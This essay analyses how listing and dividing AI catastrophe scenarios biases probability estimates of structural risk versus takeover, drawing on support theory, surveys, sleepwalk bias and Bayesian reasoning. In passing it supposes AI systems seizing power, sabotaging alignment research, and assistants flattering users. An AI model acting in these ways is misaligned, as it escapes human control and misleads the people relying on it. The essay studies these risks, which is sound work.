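Exercises meant to broaden people's thinking can have a similar effect. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that scenario exercises, in which forecasters imagined different futures, pushed the total of their probabilities for rival outcomes above 100%. Each scenario became easier to believe, and the forecasters did not lower their probabilities for the others enough to compensate. An organisation that runs a workshop on gradual disempowerment should therefore expect its members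 to leave thinking it more likely, even if the workshop contained no new evidence.

Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a journalist with a fever and a headache, and said many diagnoses were possible. When they named five, 32% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% when they named only sinusitis, which does not normally require one.

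### Evidence that fits every scenario

In support theory, support for every possibility can rise at once, even though one of a fixed set of outcomes can become more likely only if another becomes less likely.

Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people at Stanford to estimate the chance that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, given one course the student had taken. The participants knew that these were the only four options, but only seven of them gave estimates that added up to 100% or less on average. Statistics and Western civilisation suit any social scientist, so they made each major seem more likely and led to higher totals than physics or French literature did.

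Much of the news about AI is equally good evidence for several kinds of catastrophe. A model that can do a week of skilled work without supervision would be useful to a system trying to seize power, to a criminal and to a company that wants to replace its staff. Readers who consider these dangers one at a time might raise their estimates of all of them. They could be right to raise the overall chance of catastrophe, but the news would give them no reason to expect one kind more than another.

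### What people put under "other"

People tend to give too little probability to the residual category, the "other" option in a list. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this with a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. Its seven main branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch.

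Another group of mechanics saw the diagram without three of the main branches. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have grown by the share of cars in those branches, but it grew by only half that amount. The missing branches had a much larger effect on people who were not mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a similar experiment, in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust fully.

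Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations:

- Availability: people don't think of the missing causes.
- Ambiguity: people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, so some of the missing causes end up under the branches that remain.
- Credibility: people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important.

Relying on a list's author can be sensible. If a survey by AI researchers has no entry for gradual disempowerment, a respondent who knows little about it might reasonably conclude that the researchers consider it minor. But the researchers may have left it out only because it was new or because they could not define it in one line.

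Structural risk resembles a residual category in some respects, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced it to cover what misuse and accidents leave out. If people treat it as "everything else", they probably give it too little. But it also has a name and a literature of its own, and people may treat it as they would any other named danger. (Whether so broad a category can be tested against evidence is a separate problem.)

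Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two branches, while adding detail to the diagram had only small effects. If the same holds for AI, splitting structural risk into two entries would change estimates more than describing it at greater length.

### An even split over whatever is listed

The number of entries matters partly because estimates lean towards an equal share for every option on a list, as Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. They suspect that a typical person begins with an even split and then adjusts it too little for what they know. Psychologists call the result partition dependence, because estimates depend on how someone has partitioned, or divided up, the possibilities.

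With K options and no other information, an even split gives each option a probability of 1/K. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the partition also affects the answers when people give a range instead of a single number, even though a person who knows nothing could answer "between 0% and 100%" however the possibilities are divided.

The effect has replicated fairly well. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several of the original experiments in a preregistered study of 603 Americans. They found partition dependence in most of the scenarios they tested, though it was weaker than in the original study.

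Few people would split their belief perfectly evenly. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models an estimate as a mixture of the support for an event and an even split over the list. The table applies both ideas to AI, assuming that a catastrophe happens and that the evidence would justify a 20% share for structural risk. The last column shows the estimate of someone who gives equal weight to the evidence and the even split.

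| Options on the list | Structural risk under an even split | Half evidence, half even split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover, misuse, structural risk | 1/3 (33%) | 27% |
| Three kinds of takeover, misuse, structural risk | 1/5 (20%) | 20% |
| Takeover, misuse, four kinds of structural risk | 4/6 (67%) | 43% |
| Three kinds of takeover, misuse, four kinds of structural risk | 4/8 (50%) | 35% |

The same bias can therefore favour either side. Dividing takeover into a single superintelligence, a group of cooperating systems and a slow purchase of control makes structural risk look smaller, while dividing structural risk into economic, political, cultural and military forms makes it look larger. Neither list is wrong, and neither kind of catastrophe divides naturally into a set number of types.

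The second row gives the right answer only because the example assumes that the evidence supports 20%, which is also what an even split over five options gives. If the evidence supported 50%, the fourth list would be accurate instead. Nobody can pick the accurate list without already knowing what probability the evidence supports.

### Lists that lower an estimate

Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that unpacking a category can also lower its estimated probability, if the listed cases are atypical. A person who hears "structural risk" may think of mass unemployment or a nuclear crisis. If a questionnaire instead describes it as "automated grant reviews, AI-written sermons or any other structural cause", she may concentrate on the odd examples and assign the whole category a lower probability.

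In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when the details were already easy to call to mind. They attribute this to the extra effort of reading a more complicated description, which people seem to take as a sign that the event is improbable.

Unpacking a risk into specific possibilities could affect estimates of the two kinds of AI risk differently. Many people can already picture a takeover by hacking, engineered viruses or robots, so listing these would remind them of little and might only complicate the question. Fewer people have thought about how a state might behave once it no longer needs taxpayers. Unpacking both risks in equal detail could then raise estimates of structural risk more than estimates of takeover. Part of that increase would be justified if people had overlooked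 the possibility.

### How safety researchers divided up catastrophe in 2020

In an August 2020 survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to divide their belief among AI catastrophes in this way, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause, with a sixth option for anything else.

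| Option | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Superintelligence | One hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like* | Many systems seek influence, and humans permanently lose theirs |
| Part I of the same post | AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and humans permanently lose some influence |
| War | AI makes a catastrophic war between humans possible |
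| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe |
| Other scenarios | Anything else |

The median estimates for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The averages were all between 15% and 25%. An even split over six options would give each one 16.7%, so the averages are close to what people would answer if they had no idea which scenario was most likely. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

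But the similarity is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. If each respondent's six figures add up to 100%, the mean of the six averages must be 16.7%, whatever the respondents believe. Only the differences between the averages are informative. Those differences could be small because everyone gave the six possibilities similar probabilities, or because strong and opposite opinions cancelled out.

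The individual answers suggest that respondents disagreed. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more. A quarter of the estimates for superintelligence were 5% or lower, and another quarter were 20% or higher. An even split would have given each scenario at least 16.7%, but 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three.

Respondents may still have been pulled partway towards an even split. A researcher whose reasons justified 2% for misuse might have written 8% because it was one of six options. To detect this, Clarke and his colleagues would have had to give some respondents a different list. They could have combined the first two scenarios into one for half of the sample, then checked whether that half gave the combined scenario less than the other half gave the two separate scenarios in total.

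In the survey by Clarke and his colleagues, the median respondent gave a combined 50% to superintelligence and the two parts of Christiano's post. The researchers took this as a sign that worry about misaligned AI was still common but no longer the only concern. However, those scenarios were three of the six options, so an even split would also have given them 50%.

The survey's comparison of takeover with structural risk also depends on whether Part I counts as a structural risk or a takeover scenario. Whittlestone and her co-author treat it as structural, but other researchers have included it in lists of takeover scenarios. If it is structural, takeover and structural risk (including war) have two options each, so an even split across the survey's options gives each 33%. If it is a takeover scenario, takeover gets 50% and structural risk 17%. Reclassifying this one scenario would change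 the comparison from a tie to a threefold difference, even if every respondent gave the same answers.

The high figure for "other" is compatible with the fault-tree experiments. People who underestimate a residual category can still give it more than any single named option, and the researchers might have given it even more had the survey listed what it contained. They were also unusually able to think of other scenarios, since many of them invent such scenarios for a living. Most of the additional scenarios they described had never appeared in public. At least a few were variations on the named ones, which suggests that some respondents were unsure what each option covered.

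Most respondents (69%) had also lowered their estimate for superintelligence since their first year in the field. Most of the rival scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years, so researchers who once had one detailed scenario and a vague "other" now had several detailed ones. Partition dependence would produce such a decline, but so would careful reasoning, because anyone who discovers a plausible new cause of catastrophe should take some of its probability from the existing causes.

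The answers predate *Gradual Disempowerment* and capable AI agents, so they are a poor guide to what specialists believe in 2026. The 2023 AI Impacts survey and the 2026 summit survey did not ask people to divide the probability of a catastrophe among its possible causes.

### Listing the ways to survive

The same choice arises when people compare catastrophe with safety. Most writers list ways that AI could destroy humanity and leave survival as whatever remains. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, do the reverse. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

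1. Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a reason.

Humanity survives if any one of these four stories succeeds, so destruction requires all four to fail. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, as in Carlsmith's list. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is therefore 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

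Cappelen and colleagues chose this approach because a critic can easily dismiss any particular story of destruction as speculative. Someone who has to explain how humanity survives may find that explanation speculative too. For example, over the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, a ban would require rival countries to cooperate, and oversight would have to be almost perfect. They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance if the plateaus fail, to keep the chance of destruction at or below 5% (20% × 25% = 5%).

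Support theory predicts that a plain list of survival stories would make survival seem more likely, because it would remind readers of possibilities they had not considered. This is the opposite of what Cappelen and colleagues intend, but they follow each story with reasons to doubt it, which should lower the estimate again. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving some readers the four stories alone and others the stories with the objections.

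The arithmetic also depends heavily on which side the list describes. Take someone so unsure that she answers 50% to every question:

| What she considers | Chance of destruction |
| --- | --- |
| Whether any plateau occurs, then whether humanity survives without one | 25% |
| The four survival stories in turn | 6.25% |
| The four stories, then "other survival stories" | 3.1% |
| Four ways to be destroyed, each considered if the earlier ones have not happened | 93.75% |

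Her estimate moves from 6% to 94% because the list now gives four chances to be destroyed instead of four chances to survive. To be coherent, she would have to change her answers when the list changes. For instance, if she gives a 50% chance to some kind of plateau, and thinks both kinds are equally likely to succeed when she considers them in turn, she should give each about 29%, since the chance that both fail is then 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5.

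The same disagreement can look huge or modest depending on whether we compare estimates of destruction or of survival. In one of Cappelen and colleagues' examples, an optimist gives each survival story a 90% chance and a pessimist gives each 10%. Their estimates of destruction are 0.01% and 66%, a ratio of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as the ratio between the two estimates of survival, which are 99.99% and 34% and differ by a factor of about three.

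A list of survival stories can also distort the comparison between takeover and structural risk, because the stories do not apply equally well to both. Oversight, as Cappelen and colleagues define it, stops systems that have the goal of destroying humanity, but gradual disempowerment requires no such system. They count a loss of meaningful choice as destruction, but they count it as survival if AI holds political control and leaves people free in their private lives. Some versions of gradual disempowerment would therefore count as survival. Someone who works through the four stories may rightly become less worried about takeover and then become less worried about gradual disempowerment too, even though it would need its own survival stories.

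## Reasons to think structural risk is overestimated

People could notice gradual disempowerment and stop it. A forecaster who simply extrapolates a trend towards disaster leaves out this possibility, which matters more the longer people have to respond.

### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert calls this error "sleepwalk bias". In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he argues that people often underestimate how much others will do to avert a disaster they can see coming. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to save themselves from a bloody revolution. Schubert's other examples include predictions that the world would run out of resources, and the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because many programs stored years as two digits. He thinks most or all of these dangers could have become catastrophes if people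 had not worked hard to prevent them.

Schubert suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is much easier than working out how people will respond to it. The second is that people confuse predictions, which someone would bet on, with warnings, which describe what will happen unless people act. One commenter on the post gave the example of Malthus, whom many people remember for predicting that food would run out. He said this would happen if the population grew without limit, but he did not think the population had to grow that way.

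Speakers also have a reason to blur the difference between predicting disaster if nobody acts and predicting disaster outright. Everyone knows that people will take some action, so the conditional warning is not very alarming. An outright prediction is more alarming, and may prompt people to prevent the disaster, which would make the prediction wrong.

Schubert treats the bias as a reason to worry less about existential risk, though one that other reasons could outweigh. People who study these risks may already have corrected for it, or even overcorrected. He also points out that optimistic forecasts can be self-defeating too, because people who believe them may stop trying.

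### Slow harms and sudden ones

Suppose a structural trend and a takeover each have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if nobody responds. Suppose also that people have decades to deal with the trend and a 60% chance of stopping it, but only days to deal with the takeover and a 10% chance of stopping it. The real risk is then 20% for the trend and 45% for the takeover. A forecaster who ignores all responses gives 50% for both, which overstates the takeover risk by about a tenth and the structural risk by a factor of two and a half.

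One estimate from the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues may contain this error. A commenter gave a 40% chance to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy. They gave a 20% chance to a direct takeover by scheming AI, then cut this to 10% to allow for safety measures. They didn't mention a similar discount for the 40%, though they may have already included one, and such a broad category would get a high figure anyway.

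Slowness is only one factor in whether people respond. After reading the replies to his post, Schubert listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The table applies them to AI, and the judgements in the two right-hand columns are not his.

| Sleepwalking is more likely if | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The disaster comes too fast for people to react | Yes | No |
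| People cannot easily tell whether it is coming | Yes, if the AI hides its plans | Yes, because it begins as ordinary automation |
| Voters can see it but have more urgent concerns | Not once it starts | Yes |
| Conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation | Partly | Yes, because competition drives it |
| The problem is harder than people first thought | Possibly | Possibly |

Gradual disempowerment gives people time but meets several of the other conditions. Schubert suspects that forecasters expect about the same amount of sleepwalking for every problem, when it actually varies a lot. If so, they overestimate it for problems that people can easily see and solve, and underestimate it for the hardest ones. Whether his argument suggests that structural risk is overestimated therefore depends on which sort of problem structural risk is.

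### Disasters that people failed to prevent

One commenter replied to Schubert by listing disasters that people had time to stop. The crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month. Germany invaded the Soviet Union while still fighting Britain, although many of its generals had decided it must never again fight on two fronts. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, and many lifeboats left with empty seats. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders could take reckless risks because they assumed the authorities had learned to prevent recessions.

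Schubert answered that sleepwalking obviously happens. He claims only that people expect it more often than it occurs. A disaster counts against this claim if observers expected someone to prevent it and nobody did. The financial crisis fits that description best, because the traders' confidence in the authorities was part of the problem.

Lists of averted disasters are just as selective. Another commenter quoted the cartoonist Scott Adams, who says humanity always avoids slow-moving disasters it sees coming, such as famine, nuclear war and American government debt. Others objected that the Cold War ended because the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed, and that the debt was still growing. A predicted disaster may fail to arrive because people prevented it, because the danger was never real, or because everyone was lucky. The forecaster looks too pessimistic in all three cases, but only the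 first is evidence of sleepwalk bias.

Governments and companies spent about $300 billion preparing for the millennium bug, and little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the preparation worked or the danger was exaggerated. The economist John Quiggin, who thought at the time that it was exaggerated, points out in *Y2K* that schools, businesses and whole countries that had done little also had few problems. According to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, software makers had sent out repairs worldwide, which protected those who had not prepared. A software engineer replied to Quiggin that his team had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients. Researchers could have compared the countries that prepared with those that did not, but Quiggin says they did almost no serious work on this. Australia spent $12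 billion, and its Senate's review of the spending was five pages long.

### How past warnings turned out

One of Schubert's readers proposed testing this by collecting a representative sample of warnings and seeing what happened. That would be hard to do, and the closest studies all use samples that favour one answer.

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, found 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted disaster. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary of their work, reports that forecasts made before 2000 put the disaster an average of 22 years away, and later ones 21. Fischbeck thinks the mistake often lies in the step from a climate event to its consequences. Seas may rise as predicted without causing apocalyptic floods, partly because people adapt. This is close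 to what Schubert describes.

If each of those 48 forecasts had a 10% chance of coming true, and they were independent, the chance that all of them would fail is 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. But they are not independent, since they all concern the same planet and some people made several of them. Rode and Fischbeck also note that people can only ever see a truly apocalyptic forecast fail, because nobody would be left to record a success. Some of the forecasts were really warnings, and counting them as failed predictions confuses the two. For example, the future King Charles repeatedly said that ecosystems would collapse if people did not act.

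Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met this standard: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and for another third the science was still unsettled. Four is a small number for a list compiled by people looking for exaggeration, though the standard of proof was high.

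These results support those who gave the warnings, but they are not strong evidence against sleepwalk bias. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some American mountain forests. A forecaster could have been right about that danger and still overestimated the damage by ignoring the controls governments would introduce.

Governments can also take a very long time to respond. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898. It notes that prevention usually imposes immediate costs on identifiable people, whereas the harm from doing nothing comes later and is spread widely. The same would be true of gradual disempowerment, where a company that keeps its human staff pays for them now. But the agency's case studies all covered neglected dangers, so they don't show how common such neglect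 is.

Economists underestimate rather than overestimate recessions, which, like structural AI risk, have no villain. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani) studied forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 and found that forecasters badly underestimated the size of recessions until the year was almost over. A consensus of private-sector economists had predicted only five of the study's 153 recessions (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). However, those 153 don't include any recession that a central bank saw coming and prevented. The forecasters also missed strong booms, so they may be slow to predict any large change, good or bad.

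Even a representative sample might not settle the question for AI. *The lethal reality hypothesis*, an essay on why civilisation survives, argues that feedback is usually weak for existential threats. People learned to prevent famines partly by living through them, but they can't learn to prevent a permanent loss of human influence that way. Gradual disempowerment would still provide some feedback along the way, such as mass lay-offs or a government that stopped answering to voters.

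Sleepwalk bias has a plausible mechanism and some good examples, but nobody has measured how common it is or shown that it affects estimates of AI risk.

### From present harms to catastrophe

Apart from sleepwalk bias and the effect of unpacking it into a long list, structural risk could seem too likely because people can see its early stages. A voter who has watched several fabricated videos of politicians may conclude that AI will end democracy. For that to happen, the fakes would have to improve faster than people learn to distrust them, the damage would have to spread from campaigns to elections themselves, and every later attempt at repair would have to fail. Someone who starts from a familiar harm can easily overlook these steps. Fischbeck describes a similar leap in climate forecasts, but it is conjecture that this leap affects estimates of AI risk.

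In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, far more respondents were seriously concerned about false information than about most people becoming economically powerless. This is weak evidence that worry about a present harm does not automatically lead to equal worry about a structural catastrophe, at least among AI researchers.

Present harms are evidence of structural risk, because a slow catastrophe would have to begin with something like them. How much they should change an estimate depends on how much more likely they are if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Suppose layoffs caused by AI are 95% likely if gradual disempowerment is coming and 90% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so the layoffs should barely change the estimate. An event that would be rare in a healthy society, such as a parliament giving up its power to overrule an AI system, would be much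 stronger evidence.

### More years in which to go wrong

People often imagine takeover happening within a decade or two and structural decline happening over a century. If a danger has a constant yearly probability *p*, the chance that it happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares two invented rates.

| Danger | Yearly chance | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
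| Takeover | 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| Structural catastrophe | 0.2% | 3.9% | 18% |

A person who compares the chance of takeover within 20 years with the chance of structural catastrophe within 100 can find the structural catastrophe almost twice as likely, even when its yearly probability is less than half as high. Both estimates can be correct, but comparing the risks requires using the same period for each.

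Considering a longer period for structural risk than for takeover risk inflates structural risk by comparison, but it is unclear how often people make this mistake. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave somewhat lower estimates of AI catastrophe when the question had a time limit, but the survey did not test whether people use longer periods for structural risk.

The word "gradual" may also be misleading. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* cites a summary by Benjamin Todd, who thought the process could take five to ten years, and adds that people could lose their last chance to stop it even sooner. A forecaster who dates the catastrophe from the loss of that chance would not need a longer horizon for gradual disempowerment than for many takeover scenarios. The table also assumes that the yearly probability stays constant. If people learn to manage the danger, later years add less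 risk than the formula implies.

### Respectability

Concerns about inequality and weak institutions may also sound more respectable than concerns about AI takeover, which invite comparisons to *The Terminator*. Some experts might therefore emphasise structural risk to avoid ridicule, and their listeners might then think it is the more serious danger.

This is conjecture supported by little more than anecdotes. The economist Tyler Cowen called the case for gradual disempowerment "one of the smarter arguments" he had seen, though he was far from convinced. A leading machine-learning conference accepted *Position*, the shorter version of the paper. Neither fact shows a preference for structural risk, because a good argument deserves praise and conferences also publish work on takeover.

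Concern for reputation can also lead people to emphasize takeover. Takeover is the established subject among AI safety researchers, and Kulveit thinks their careers depend on keeping to established ideas. Economists and officials may therefore be more likely than AI safety specialists to favor structural risk in order to seem respectable. Researchers could test for this by asking the same experts for estimates both under their own names and anonymously. If the anonymous estimates of structural risk are lower relative to takeover, concern for respectability probably inflated the named ones.

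### What critics say the authors overlooked

Some critics think people who worry about gradual disempowerment forget that humans will have AI to help them. Tom Davidson, who also studies how people might use AI to stage coups, argues this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems do what their users want, leaders could ask truthful AI advisers, far cleverer than any human, where current policies will lead, and would have years to act on the answer. He therefore suggests leaving much of the work on this risk until the problem appears. He thinks all humans could lose their influence even if alignment is solved. But he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, an estimate he made after a couple of days with the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper.

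Davidson also thinks the argument skips two steps. The end of wages alone would not end human economic influence, because profits would go to the owners of capital, who are people. A state that no longer needs workers might neglect most of its citizens, but he sees little reason why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would also lose power.

One author replied that property and taxation both depend on the state, so an economy without wages would make people rely more on the state's goodwill. Formal ownership may also give little control. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. A commenter objected that English kings lost their power by force. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and a later rebellion drove out James II, which is closer to a takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

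Another author asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. He cited the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's name for the idea that an AI that serves unwise people's preferences will not make them wise. If a minister prefers flattery to bad news, an obedient assistant might flatter him. Davidson developed this idea when he tried to write the best case for the theory. In his version, companies stop selling truthful AI because customers dislike it, so the warning never comes. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

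One of Kulveit's co-authors conceded that the paper had not directly addressed the objection that AI loyal to its user would help the user escape a destructive race. He answered that the outcome depends on how hard it is for rivals to cooperate. If cooperation is easy, people may be fine, and if it is hard, they might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open". This version of the argument does not show sleepwalk bias, because it assumes that people see the danger but cannot cooperate well enough to avoid it.

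Another critic could not think of a plausible story in which AI systems end up with all the power, because shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians have such strong reasons to keep it. He asked for one concrete example as an "existence proof", which would show that the outcome is possible but not that it is likely.

Cowen questioned the starting point of these forecasts by asking when humans were ever in control. If people have little collective control now, a forecaster who assumes they have a lot of it to lose exaggerates the change. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* responds that people can matter even if no one is in control, as long as institutions need their cooperation.

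Even if Davidson is right, structural risk as a whole may not be much smaller. He accepts that markets and competition could leave a small elite with nearly all the power without anyone trying to seize it. That outcome is also structural, so moving probability to it from gradual disempowerment would not change the total structural risk.

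## The charge that structural risk cannot be proved wrong

People who think structural risk is overestimated usually accept that evidence could make it look larger or smaller. A harsher criticism is that no evidence could prove the theory wrong. This can mean three things. The category may have no clear limits, so that any catastrophe can count as structural. The theory may fit every observation, because the harm it predicts is always still to come. Or nobody may have said how much influence people must lose before they count as "disempowered". A theory could have one of these faults without the others.

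### Where the category ends

Davidson makes the complaint about unclear boundaries in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He sees gradual disempowerment as "a useful lens on the risks of power concentration and misalignment" rather than a separate danger. In his view, some convincing versions of the story need AI systems whose goals differ from what people want, so they are cases of misalignment. The rest leave a few people in charge, which means power has become concentrated but humanity as a whole has not lost it.

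A co-author of the paper replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned system does roughly what its developer wants, people could lose their influence to aligned systems. If it does what humanity as a whole would want on full reflection, gradual disempowerment is misalignment by definition. The disagreement was only partly about the definition, because Davidson answered that even if systems were aligned only in the weaker sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

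He also doubts that there is much room between the two dangers. The theory is most distinctive when AI is persistently a little misaligned but not trying to take over. Davidson expects people to put millions of AIs to work researching that problem. Either they make progress and alignment keeps improving, or they fail, perhaps because they are sabotaging the work, which would be the familiar scenario of power-seeking AI. He allows that moderate misalignment might persist anyway. This part of the dispute over the theory's boundaries yields a testable prediction, because developers can see whether moderate faults such as flattery shrink as their systems improve.

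The boundary between takeover and structural risk is hardest to draw when a takeover follows a race between companies. Suppose a company skips its safety tests because a rival is about to release a similar product, and its system then seizes power. Someone who sorts catastrophes by their last step will call this a takeover, while someone who sorts them by cause may call it structural. Say takeover has a 10% chance, including 7 percentage points from races, and gradual disempowerment without a takeover has a 6% chance. With these same estimates, takeover is the larger risk (10% to 6%) when sorted by last step, but structural risk is larger (13% to 3%) when sorted by cause.

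Zwetsloot and Dafoe's original idea helps here because it is about how much depends on any one agent. If the rival would have released an equally dangerous system a month later, restraint by the first company would have changed little, and most of the blame belongs to the race. If no rival was close, the company was simply reckless. People will still disagree about what the rival would have done, but that is a disagreement about facts, and a vague boundary between structural and other risks doesn't make either less likely.

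### What Popper's test requires

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" meets this criterion because one black swan would refute it. A single sighting would prove the claim "There is a black swan somewhere", but no finite search could refute it, so it does not meet the criterion. Popper meant to separate science from other kinds of claim, and he did not think that everything outside science was false.

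Believers in the danger claim that AI will one day deprive people of their influence. This has the same form as the claim that a black swan exists somewhere, and no uneventful year can refute it. Sceptics claim that AI will never do this, which could be proved wrong at any time. This difference follows from the form of the two claims and is not evidence about which of them is true.

A deadline would make the claim refutable, but adding a probability would make it irrefutable again. If a forecaster says "20% by 2100", neither a catastrophe nor its absence contradicts her. Popper knew that probability claims have this problem, since even a fair coin could come up heads a thousand times in a row. He proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as refutations. That works for a coin, which anyone can toss again, but not for a forecast about the twenty-first century, which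 will happen only once.

One weaker test is to check the forecaster's record on other questions that resolve sooner. Another is to compare her forecast with a rival's. If she gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and he gives it 2%, a century without one favours him by 98 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, while a catastrophe would favour her by 10 to 1. The most useful test before 2100 is to ask what each of them expects to happen in the meantime, since an observation can help decide between two theories only if they give it different probabilities.

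Accounts of structural risk often give little detail about what to expect along the way. Davidson found the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper's discussion of the state too abstract to assess. He wanted examples of harmful things that governments or companies would have strong incentives to do, such as stopping food production, and some analysis of how strong those incentives would be.

A theory has a more serious problem if opposite events both count as support for it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) comes close to this when it discusses contestability registers, which are formal channels for objecting to an AI system's decisions. The paper argues that these safeguards can reduce people's influence rather than protect it, because institutions that appear to take objections seriously gain the legitimacy to delegate even more to AI. It calls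 this "legitimacy laundering".

The mechanism is plausible, and bureaucracies did similar things long before AI. But probability theory limits how anyone can use it. A person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose she gives gradual disempowerment a 30% chance and thinks a government is equally likely to set up a register or not. If a register would raise her estimate to 35%, its absence must lower it to 25%. Raising the estimate in both cases would be incoherent.

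The paper says only that registers *can* speed up disempowerment, so it does not make this error. Researchers could also test the idea by comparing agencies that set up registers with similar agencies that did not. The idea would gain support if the agencies with registers went on to hand more decisions to AI, and lose some support if they handed over fewer.

### Bayes' rule and the catch-all hypothesis

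Bayes' rule replaces the question of whether an observation refutes a hypothesis with the question of how far it should move an estimate. Suppose someone gives gradual disempowerment a 30% chance this century. Ten years then pass in which AI improves while human earnings and political influence stay stable. She thinks such a decade is 60% likely if the hypothesis is true, since the decline could begin later, and 90% likely if it is false. Her new estimate should be

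(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.81 ≈ 22%.

The stable decade lowered her 30% estimate for the hypothesis by about a quarter, though it did not refute it. If she had thought such a decade 90% likely whether or not the hypothesis was true, her estimate would have stayed at 30%. The most serious thing critics could mean by calling structural risk unfalsifiable is that every observation is equally likely either way.

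The 60% in this example is itself an average over the different ways people might lose their influence. If E is the observation, H the hypothesis, and H₁, H₂ and so on the separate cases that H covers, then

P(E given H) = P(E given H₁) × P(H₁ given H) + P(E given H₂) × P(H₂ given H) + …

A broad hypothesis's prediction is an average of its cases' predictions, so it can't be more extreme than the most extreme of them and tends to be less extreme. The table shows this for one person with one consistent set of beliefs, varying only the breadth of the hypothesis.

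| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a stable decade if true | Chance if false | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wages collapse first, and people then lose their influence | 10% | 20% | 88% | 2.5% |
| Gradual disempowerment by any route | 30% | 60% | 90% | 22% |
| Any structural catastrophe, including a war that AI made more likely | 40% | 68% | 90% | 33% |

The story about wages loses three quarters of its probability, while the broadest hypothesis loses only a sixth. A broader hypothesis starts with a higher probability, but evidence can show less about it. The broad hypothesis is still more likely than any of the cases it covers, both before and after the decade. But anyone who wants to learn from events should make predictions from the narrower versions, and should not present the broad one as equally testable.

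The figures for what happens if the hypothesis is false are harder to defend than they look. The philosopher Abner Shimony pointed out this problem in 1970. A hypothesis is false if any of its alternatives is true, and nobody has thought of all the alternatives. Shimony called the possibility that none of the proposed theories is correct the "catch-all hypothesis", which is like the "other" option in a survey. Using Bayes' rule in full requires knowing how likely an observation would be under the catch-all, which includes theories that no one has formulated.

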